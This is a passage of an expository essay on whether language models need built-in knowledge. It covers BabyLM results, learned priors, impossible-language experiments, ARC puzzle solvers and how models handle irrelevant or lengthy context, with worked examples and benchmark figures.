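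Several ways of making training more like childhood have not closed the gap. The most popular, presenting easy sentences before hard ones, has rarely helped, and adding pictures has not helped either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61 per cent on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, although child-oriented text did help on PoSH-Bench. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and these networks learn differently, because a good model of a child should be affected by whether it is trained on the kind of language children hear.

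Built-in grammar has not yet been shown to make up for the networks' shortcomings in the competition. In Hu and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 results, designs with a deliberate linguistic bias scored about seven points lower than others. The entrants may have built in the wrong things, or built them in badly.

### Giving a network a learned prior

R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) gave a network a linguistic bias without redesigning it. They started from a Bayesian model, a program that evaluates explicit hypotheses against the evidence. Its hypotheses were descriptions of artificial languages, built from pieces such as "repeat this" and "put one of these inside another", and the model favored short descriptions. In one of these languages, the only sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on.

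They then transferred this preference to a network by the two-level training that Tenenbaum and McCoy used for alternating numbers. The practice tasks were thousands of artificial languages drawn at random, with simpler ones more likely to be drawn. The trained network learned new artificial languages from a handful of examples nearly as well as the Bayesian model did. It took minutes, while the Bayesian model could take days. A network of the same design that started from random weights needed far more examples.

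McCoy and Griffiths also trained both versions on English, using fewer than 10 million words of speech to children, and the one with the learned prior predicted new sentences only slightly better. A prior can therefore greatly reduce the data needed to learn languages like those it came from. But most of what a learner has to pick up from English text is probably something else, such as thousands of words and which words they appear with, and a bias toward repetition and nesting helps little with that.

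The experiment also shows that a learner's biases need not come from its architecture. The network with the learned prior had exactly the same architecture as the ordinary one, and its bias towards language-like patterns lay entirely in its starting weights. The hard part was supplying that bias, which was done by the outer round of training and by the researchers, who chose the pieces from which the artificial languages were made. Evolution could have prepared a child's brain in a similar way, without anything that looks like a grammar module.

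### Do language models refute innate grammar?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He wrote that they learn grammar very well although their architecture is "relatively unconstrained", and that methods for training them on small amounts of text will inevitably improve. If both points hold, a learner with no built-in grammar could learn grammar from a child's experience.

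In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reject both. They argue that if networks were so unconstrained, engineers would not need to keep adjusting their layers and settings. They also cite an experiment in which several network designs learned from a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a rule based on word order. Transformers and some older networks with an attention mechanism adopted the hierarchical rule, while other designs adopted the word-order rule. The designs therefore had different biases, even though nobody had set out to give them any.

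Kodner and colleagues base their argument about data on computational learning theory, which studies what learners can achieve with limited examples and time. A learner has to trade off the range of languages it can acquire, the kinds of data it can handle and the resources it uses. Piantadosi had appealed to a proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that an ideal learner can acquire any computable language from examples alone. Kodner and colleagues point out that this learner only has to succeed on data that a computable process generates, and that it performs calculations no computer could carry out. They conclude that a learner has to search a restricted set of possibilities to learn from feasible amounts of data in feasible time.

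Chemla and Nefdt are right that a transformer is not a blank slate, and right about Chater and Vitányi's proof. But they move too quickly when they ask what the biases that Piantadosi would allow could be, "if not some form of the Universal Grammar" he rejects. A bias counts as universal grammar only if it is about grammar. A preference for simple rules and a tendency to build complicated features out of simple ones are both biases, but both also help in learning from photographs. Transformers classify images with almost the same design, which counts against the view that the design encodes grammar, even if, as they argue, laboratories selected it partly for its success with language.

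A learner also doesn't have to rule out most grammars. The error formula that Goldblum and colleagues used shows that a learner with a strong enough preference among rules can need only a few examples, however many rules remain possible. The formula doesn't show that the learner can find the right rule in a reasonable time. Kodner and colleagues have the stronger case on that point, because parity is a simple rule that can take too long to find. Only experiments can settle whether English grammar resembles parity in this respect.

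Critics of Piantadosi's second point saw no trend towards small data and doubted that one would come, but within months the best BabyLM entry matched Llama 2 on BLiMP. They had also warned that such tests might reward shortcuts, and the poor results on questions support that warning. Bazin and colleagues judge that BabyLM has neither refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. That seems correct, although the results have narrowed the dispute. A general learner can acquire a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, if it is trained on them hundreds of times, but under those conditions it has not acquired the constructions that the argument was about.

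### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky has another objection, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. He says language models learn impossible languages, ones that no human community could speak, as readily as real ones, and so we can learn nothing about human language from them. Pinker and Prince made the same objection about single verbs, using the example of saying them backwards, and Chomsky's version covers whole sentences.

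Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of the BabyLM text. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme, and others reversed all or part of the sentence. In another, the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb. No known language has a rule that counts words like this. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. They did worst on randomly shuffled text, while their results on reversed sentences were much closer to those on ordinary English.

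Some of these differences have nothing to do with the learner. Random shuffling adds disorder that nobody could predict, so any learner would do worse. Reversal is a fairer test, because the probability of a whole sentence is the same in either direction. For three words,

P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × P(w₃ given w₁ and w₂) = P(w₃) × P(w₂ given w₃) × P(w₁ given w₂ and w₃)

A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well on English forwards and backwards, so the small gap between the two must come from the network's own biases.

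Later results conflict. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to a dozen languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it. But some altered versions of one language were easier to learn than another real language. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of languages and alterations. In most cases the model learned the real and altered versions equally well, and they found no measure that reliably separated real languages from impossible ones. The results seem to depend heavily on which alterations the researchers choose.

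The linguist Tim Hunter (2025) identified a flaw in Kallini and colleagues' most important comparison. They contrasted a marker placed four words after the verb with one placed right beside it. The second rule is more natural, but it is also more local, and neither rule requires the learner to group words into phrases. A network that uses nearby words more easily than distant ones would therefore learn the second rule more easily, even without any representation of grammatical structure.

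That explanation fits most of the positive results, since shuffling also separates words that belong together. A bias towards nearby words is real and useful, but it would help with music or computer code as well as with sentences. It resembles the bias in animal conditioning towards events that follow one another closely, and is no more specific to grammar. A better test would compare a rule based on phrases with an unnatural rule that is just as local. Even then, researchers could not run the same test on children, because nobody can bring up a child on reversed English. The belief that such languages are impossible for children therefore rests largely on the fact that no known community speaks one.

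## Finding an unseen rule from a few examples in the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle has a different hidden rule that turns an input grid of coloured cells into an output grid. The solver sees about three examples of the rule, whereas a child learning grammar hears millions of words. The solver then gets another input grid and has two attempts to produce the correct output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

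Any test of intelligence assumes some knowledge, so Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) listed what ARC assumes. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) summarises the list as objects, goals, numbers and counting, and basic geometry and topology. The list draws on research into "core knowledge", which psychologists believe is innate or develops very early. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues write in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, and that the puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

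Chollet agrees with Tooby and Cosmides that people start with knowledge of particular subjects, but he expects a small amount of it to be enough for an endless variety of new problems. A machine that does well on ARC must have the same knowledge or a substitute for it, and one can ask where the machine got it.

The stock of core knowledge may be larger than the list suggests. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) calls the core knowledge the puzzles require "enormously open-ended", because even recognising an object can depend on context. Two red squares that touch might be one object in one puzzle and two in another.

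### A puzzle about falling squares

The following ARC-style puzzle has only three rows and three columns. R, B and G are red, blue and green squares, and a dot is an empty cell. The rows are listed from top to bottom, with slashes between them.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | R · · / · B · / · · · | · · · / · · · / R B · |
| Second pair | · · G / · · · / R · · | · · · / · · · / R · G |
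| Test | B · G / · · · / R · · | ? |

In the first pair, the squares might be falling to the bottom of their columns or packing into the bottom row from the left. The second pair rules out packing, which would have put the green square next to the red one, so the squares are falling.

The test grid has a blue square above a red one, but neither example pair shows two squares in the same column. If the squares are solid, blue lands on red, and the answer is · · · / B · · / R · G. If the colours run down like paint, blue covers red, and the answer is · · · / · · · / B · G. Both rules fit the examples, but most people would probably choose the solid squares. Tooby and Cosmides would say that these people are using their frame for physical objects.

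There are 10^9 possible three-by-three grids with ten colours, and a rule has to give an output for each. The two example pairs specify two of those billion outputs.

### Counting the programs

A computer can look for the rule by trying programs until one reproduces the examples. Suppose each instruction names two cells and means "if the first is coloured and the second is empty, move the colour there". Nine cells allow 9 × 8 = 72 instructions. Suppose a second language has 20 operations that act on the whole grid, such as "rotate", "reflect", "recolour" and "let everything fall". The number of programs grows as follows:

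| Length of program | 72 cell instructions | 20 whole-grid operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 20 |
| 2 | 5,184 | 400 |
| 3 | 373,248 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 139 billion | 64 million |
| 9 | 5.2 × 10^16 | 512 billion |

With cell instructions, the shortest programs that reproduce both output grids have three instructions. Six programs of this length work, and they make the same three moves in different orders: top left to bottom left, centre to bottom centre, and top right to bottom right. All six fail the test because they leave the blue square at the top, as the red square occupies the only cell it could move to. A preference for short programs leads to the wrong rule here because the language has no short way to describe falling.

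A program that makes squares fall correctly in any three-by-three grid takes nine instructions, three for each column. At least 45,000 of the nine-instruction programs work, but a random search would need about a trillion tries to find one. At a million tries a second, the search would take about 13 days. On a 30-by-30 grid, the same kind of program takes 13,050 instructions, each chosen from 809,100 possible instructions.

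With whole-grid operations, the search succeeds within 20 tries on a grid of any size, because one of the operations is the answer. If "let everything fall" were not among them, the search could fail however long it ran. Rotations, reflections and recolourings never change the distance between two squares, but in the first pair the red and blue squares start diagonal to each other and end side by side. Whoever wrote the language had already done the hard part, which was guessing that things might fall. The combinatorial explosion also returns when a puzzle needs many steps, as the last row of the table shows.

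### Search over hand-written operations

The leading entries in the first public ARC contest, in 2020, mostly worked this way, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The winner, Johan Sonne Wind, wrote 142 operations, many of them variants of each other, and a program that chained up to four at a time. That allows about 400 million chains, few enough for an ordinary computer to search, and the program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Scores then rose only slowly for several years.

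Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a recent program that uses the same idea more cheaply and contains no neural network. It keeps a population of programs, varies them and favours those that give the shortest description of the examples. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on core knowledge, guide what it tries next. AlexNot solved 13.3 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection from 2025, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035 each.

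Case and Danger also built a version that rediscovered known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements. The search method is therefore general, and the knowledge about grids is a separate part, much as in Samuels's Library Model. But people wrote the knowledge about grids, so AlexNot shows that a general search can use a library and leaves open whether it could work without one.

### Networks that learn from the puzzles alone

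Two designs from 2025 replaced the hand-written operations with small neural networks and used no text or photographs.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights on each puzzle, learns from that puzzle alone and then starts again on the next. The network turns a hidden code into a complete set of grids, and gradient descent adjusts the code and the weights together to reduce

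total length = bits in the code + bits needed to correct the grids

At first every colour is about equally likely, so each cell takes about 3.3 bits to correct and a nine-cell grid takes about 30. If the network later gives the right colour in each cell a probability of 0.99, the whole grid takes 0.13 bits. Each cell that becomes more predictable lowers the total a little, so the network is scored on partial progress, whereas a search over programs usually scores each program only as a pass or a fail. The network also fills in the unknown test output, which does not count towards the total, and Liao and Gu take as the answer the output it produces when its description of the known grids is short.

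Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the original collection, ARC-AGI-1, and 4 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics card.

Liao and Gu supplied a good deal through the design of the network. Its output changes in step with the puzzle if somebody

- puts the example pairs in a different order,
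- swaps the colours, or
- rotates or reflects all the grids.

The network also has layers that pass information along rows, columns and diagonals, which help it extend or connect shapes. It can fill in gaps, crop pictures and join dots, but it generally fails at counting and at repeating an operation many times. It has no built-in knowledge of numbers, and a single puzzle is not enough to learn them from.

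The symmetries are knowledge about ARC puzzles, though very abstract knowledge. They make a puzzle with rising squares exactly as natural as one with falling squares, but a person who has lived with gravity would probably think of falling first.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights and keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes in memory. It updates the notes several times based on the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to revise the draft. It repeats this process up to 16 times. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

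Chollet and colleagues group this model with networks that learn only from the puzzle in hand, but it learns from about a thousand puzzles together. These are the public training puzzles, the example pairs of the puzzles on which it will be tested, and 160 more from ConceptARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau multiplied them by making up to 1,000 altered copies of each, with

- the colours other than black swapped at random,
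- the grids rotated or reflected, and
- the pictures shifted within the frame.

Swapping nine colours and turning or reflecting the grid gives 9! × 8, or about 2.9 million, versions of a puzzle, even without the shifts. In testing, the model answers many altered copies, a program reverses the alterations, and the two most common answers become its two attempts. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, a later analysis, found that this vote added about 11 percentage points and that the model solved nothing when given the wrong label for a puzzle. The label is a set of numbers that the model learns for each puzzle in training. Much of what it learns about a rule therefore depends on that label, and it needs further training for a new puzzle.

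Learning from many puzzles together is also cheap. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, for 67 cents. The model more than doubled CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that a model can learn some things from other puzzles that it cannot learn from a single one. By December 2026, a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch had reached 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

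### Language models that write and test rules

Large language models brought in knowledge from outside the puzzles. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Several thousand programs are a tiny sample of the possible Python programs, so most of the model's guesses must have been plausible ones.

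In later systems, the model proposes rules, a program checks them against the example pairs, and the model uses the results to revise the best ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two such systems. Jeremy Berman's, which states its rules in English, scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's scored 77.1 and 26.0 per cent, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Pang's system saves useful pieces of earlier programs in a library, so its list of operations grows without a person writing new ones.

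Models that reason at length do much of this proposing and checking in their own text. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while its slower Deep Think version used 138,000. A company called Poetiq added an outer loop of checking and revision to Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

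*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest systems in the 2026 contest. Several copies of an open model with 176 billion weights write and test programs in separate workspaces. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The contest bans internet access, so Frieder had to shrink the model to fit on four modest graphics processors, where it ran for twelve hours. The system scored 87.2 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices, including further training on the system's own attempts, rather than to any single one.

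The solvers differ most in where their knowledge of plausible rules came from:

| Solver | Weights | Learned from | Computing | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | None | Nothing; people wrote its operations | $0.000035 per puzzle | – | 13.3% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One puzzle at a time | 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | About 1,000 puzzles, with altered copies | About three days on four data-centre processors | 45% | 8% |
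| Frieder's agents | 176 billion before shrinking | Large-scale pretraining, then practice | Twelve hours on four processors for the whole test | – | 87.2% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the last row and the others is too large to be explained by the choice of puzzles. The language model has learned from a great deal of text and code in which people describe objects, count things and write programs. It has no list of grid operations and no built-in symmetries, but it can try "the squares fall" early because people often describe things that way. As with GPT-5 on parity, the examples then show whether the guess was right.

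### Scores at the end of 2026

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, published its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent; the previous year's winner scored 24.03 per cent. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

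Commercial models have become cheap as well. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 89.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, at 2 cents per puzzle. It scored 61.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at 4 cents per puzzle. Less than a year earlier, Poetiq's loop had achieved a lower score on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per puzzle.

Human scores depend on who takes the test and whether their results are averaged or combined. Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 online workers who averaged 76 per cent on the public training puzzles and 64 per cent on the harder public evaluation puzzles. About ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99 per cent of cases. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public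 had solved. This is why people are often said to score 100 per cent, but that is a group's combined score, and an individual would usually score less. Chen's system may well do better than a typical person.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to act to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs. People can solve every game, but The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1 per cent.

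GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. By December, its successor had reached 100 per cent with preserved reasoning and 70.3 per cent without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under standard conditions, 81.2 per cent.

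Some of the early failures had little to do with finding rules. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 roughly tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules again.

### Does practice on similar puzzles explain the gains?

The argument over practice began before the recent scores. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1 after OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Critics thought this training undermined the result. But Chollet had published those puzzles so that solvers could learn the format and the core knowledge, and the test puzzles were different.

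Chollet and colleagues now think that practice does distort the scores. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. They conclude that its training data included a lot of ARC material. They think a model can overfit without having seen the hidden puzzles, if these are similar enough to the public ones. They do not know whether the laboratories did this deliberately, and they say they cannot measure how much it helped.

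The colour names are good evidence of exposure, but we can infer little from them about its effect, since knowing that 3 means green does not tell a solver that the rule is for squares to fall. Other evidence suggests that practice matters a great deal. The 2025 winner relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, and Vakde notes that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles. A solver that has learned those concepts still has to find the right combination, but it has far fewer possibilities to search than one that has to invent them.

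Measuring the effect of practice directly would require training the same large model with and without ARC-like puzzles. The result would matter for ranking models but less for Tooby and Cosmides's argument, because people supplied concepts whether the gains come from practice or from general pretraining. They put these concepts into the puzzles they designed and many of the same ones into the text and code they wrote.

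ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for the sceptics, because its format was new and scores rose within six months. Laboratories could have practised on its public games or built similar ones, so practice may explain the quick rise. But ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra played, and found that the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. In the earlier program searches, a person had to write the language first.

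## How language models handle irrelevant facts and long prompts

An ARC puzzle contains little besides the evidence needed to solve it. In practical use, a language model's prompt (the text it receives before it answers) is often much more cluttered. It may include a question, several documents and hours of the model's own earlier output. Most of this is irrelevant to the next step, so the model has to pick out the relevant parts.

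### How attention weighs each word

A transformer picks out the relevant parts of a prompt with a calculation called attention. Each layer updates the numbers that represent a token by mixing in information from the other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter in that context (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

In "Anna's cat hurt itself", for example, the model has to connect "itself" with the cat and not with Anna. Treat each word as one token. The layer computes three short lists of numbers for every word: a query, which represents what the word needs from others, a key, which represents what it can offer them, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Suppose the query for "itself" is (2, 1). To score each word, the layer multiplies this query by the word's key, entry by entry, and adds the results. The key for "cat" is (1, 1), so its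 score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The layer then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the words

| Word | Key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (0, 1) |
| cat | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.76 | (1, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
| itself | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (0, 0) |

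Finally, the layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives (0.76, 0.10). If the first entry stands for "animal" and the second for "person", the model now represents "itself" as referring mainly to an animal.

The numbers in this example are made up. Real models use much longer lists, divide the scores by a fixed number before converting them, and run many such calculations side by side in every layer. Gradient descent trains the part of the network that produces the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to write a rule about pronouns.

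Even "hurt", with the lowest score, gets a weight of 0.04. Since e raised to any power is positive, no word's weight is exactly zero, and the model excludes nothing in the prompt before making the comparison. As a result, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion. Models that write text compare each token only with itself and earlier ones, which roughly halves the work but doesn't change how fast it grows. Long prompts therefore take a lot of computation, but this isn't a combinatorial explosion, because doubling the length only quadruples the work. Some designs skip many of the comparisons to save work, but they need a way to choose which ones to skip.

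### Does attention meet Fodor's demand?

Fodor held that any fact might be relevant to any question. Attention comes close to allowing for this within the prompt. If a prompt contains a report on tree rings and a question about ancient solar storms, the model compares the two without being told that botany can bear on astronomy. Unlike Dennett's robot, which examined irrelevant implications one after another until the bomb went off, the model makes all the comparisons in a layer at once.

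Attention's comparisons help only if the relevant fact gets a high score, which depends on what the model learned in training. Attention also compares what is already in the prompt, whereas Dennett's first robot failed because it didn't infer a consequence of a fact it already had. A model given the fact that the bomb is on the wagon still has to infer that pulling the wagon will move the bomb too. It can do this in its later layers or in written reasoning, but it can't write out every consequence of every fact.

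A model can also draw on what it learned in training, so it may bring up tree rings without any report in the prompt. But a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the trained network, such as the contents of an email that arrived this morning, can't affect the answer. Attention therefore meets Fodor's demand only for facts that something else has already put in the prompt or the network.

### One irrelevant sentence

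Early experiments suggested that models often failed to recognise what was relevant even in very short prompts. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that models of the time could solve and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so she spends $48 a year. When the researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months, the model used the 10 in its calculation and answered $960.

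OpenAI's Codex solved 95 per cent of the original problems when it reasoned step by step, but 72.4 per cent of those with an added irrelevant sentence. It solved every version of only six of the 100 problems. This measure is harsh because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that was right 97 per cent of the time, with errors spread at random, would solve every version of only about 30 problems.

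Accuracy was lower when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1 per cent) than when it was about something else (80.7 per cent). Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy to 77.8 per cent, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1 per cent. Codex could therefore often solve the problem despite the extra sentence, but not reliably.

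A year later, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported larger drops in accuracy when the added sentences seemed more relevant. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such sentences added, accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent for GPT-4o, from 92.7 to 77.4 per cent for o1-preview, and from 80.7 to 18.0 per cent for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The models generally did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

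### When is a fact really irrelevant?

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the kiwi test in March with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the original problems, so Opus wrote new distracting sentences for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the sentences and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the models scored at most two points lower with the distracting sentence than without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

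GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so progress since then can't explain why its drop disappeared. Much of the original effect may have come from sentences that a reasonable reader would take into account. People rarely mention without a reason that five kiwis were small, so a solver may guess that the small ones shouldn't count.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The check removed a sentence saying that some items "were on sale for €12 each" last month, on the grounds that either price might be valid, but a careful reader would normally use the current price. In 2024, o1-preview got a similar question wrong. It was asked what Liam should pay now, and the question mentioned that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year. The model took 10 per cent off the current prices. By removing cases like this, the check may have left mainly distractions that are easy to dismiss. Of the two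 models that checked the sentences, one kept 12 per cent and the other 36 per cent, although the drop vanished under either selection.

The rerun therefore shows that models can ignore a plainly irrelevant sentence in school arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well they handle one that merely looks relevant. People don't always ignore irrelevant information either. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which it made some children and adults worse at solving problems, and Millière and Buckner note that people more readily accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable.

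### Distractions in harder tasks

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested reasoning models from 2025 on 11 sets of problems. They gave each problem alone, with a random document, with an unrelated conversation, or with misleading text that a language model had written to resemble the question. Four of the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the effect depends on the task:

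| Task | Problem alone | Random document | Unrelated conversation | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Advanced science questions | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Questions that combine several documents | 84.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 33.0% |
| Customer service for a shop, using software tools | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |

Adding a random document made little difference to accuracy on questions about other documents, but adding misleading text cut accuracy by more than half. Misleading text competes with the real evidence, and a person might also believe it. The losses from unrelated conversations are stronger evidence of a problem with relevance, because those conversations had nothing to do with the task.

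The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80 per cent, is misleadingly large. It comes from a small model and a harmonic mean, an average in which one very low score outweighs many higher ones. The model's score on the shop task fell from 10.2 to 0.8 per cent. With an ordinary average over the 11 sets, its overall score would have fallen by about 45 per cent, still a large loss.

*DAGGER* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems in Bangla and found that reasoning models resisted distractions much better than standard ones. They still lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, though, and used about five times as many tokens. In Lee and colleagues' tests, by contrast, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when the prompt contained distractions. The models may have built on the misleading material, but it could also be that harder problems led to both longer reasoning and more errors.

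Training can make models better at ignoring irrelevant facts. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that errors grew with the number of distracting facts, and grew faster on problems with more steps. Training on problems with many distracting facts made models more robust, even on types of problem outside the training set. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights by rewarding correct answers, which raised its average score with misleading text from 24.6 to 31.5. Also rewarding it for identifying the helpful information raised the score to 33.4. Most of the gain came from the reward for correct answers, so the model learned much of what to ignore without anyone marking it.

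### Is length itself the problem?

The attention formula suggests that extra text could do harm if even one irrelevant word scores high, or if many low-scoring words add up. In the example with the cat, one extra word with a score of 3, the same as that of "cat", would lower the weight of "cat" from 0.76 to 0.43. Adding 1,000 words with a score of −8 instead would lower it only to 0.75, but a million such words would lower it to 0.06. A model can therefore cope with a long prompt if it scores irrelevant text low enough, but the longer the prompt, the lower those scores have to be.

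Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well small open models with up to 3 billion weights retrieve a fact from a long prompt. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. When Liu surrounded the sentence with random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion weights was right at least 96 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens. When Liu instead filled the space with similar statements about codes, the same model was right only 11 to 21 per cent of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

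The second result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because some of the added statements gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the prompt marked 4821 as the right one. Prompts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these conflicting codes on average, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. When prompts of up to 2,048 tokens contained codes for other things but no conflicting code for the river, the models were right at least 97 per cent of the time. So in short prompts they could distinguish the river's code from very similar but irrelevant statements. The experiment doesn't show whether they could still do so in longer ones, because every longer prompt of this kind contained a conflicting code.

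Liu also measured how much attention the models gave to the sentence with the code. That attention explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how far their confidence in the right code fell, while length explained at most 8 per cent. The correlation fits the idea that statements compete for attention, but Liu did not alter the attention directly to test whether it caused the errors.

Finding a code is easier than reasoning about a long text, and length may matter more for reasoning. On a test of exam questions, the same 1.5-billion-weight model scored 59.1 per cent without filler and 57.5 per cent with ordinary filler that brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens. With blank space instead, it scored 36.0 per cent. Blank space contains nothing that could compete as an answer, so competition between statements can't fully explain why longer prompts lower scores. Long stretches of blank space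 are probably rare in training text, which may be why the score fell so much.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes another way extra text can do harm. Adding a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, by 18 per cent on average, and longer additions shortened it by 50 per cent. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. Irrelevant text can therefore make a model do worse by causing it to stop reasoning too soon, even if the model uses none of that text in its answer.

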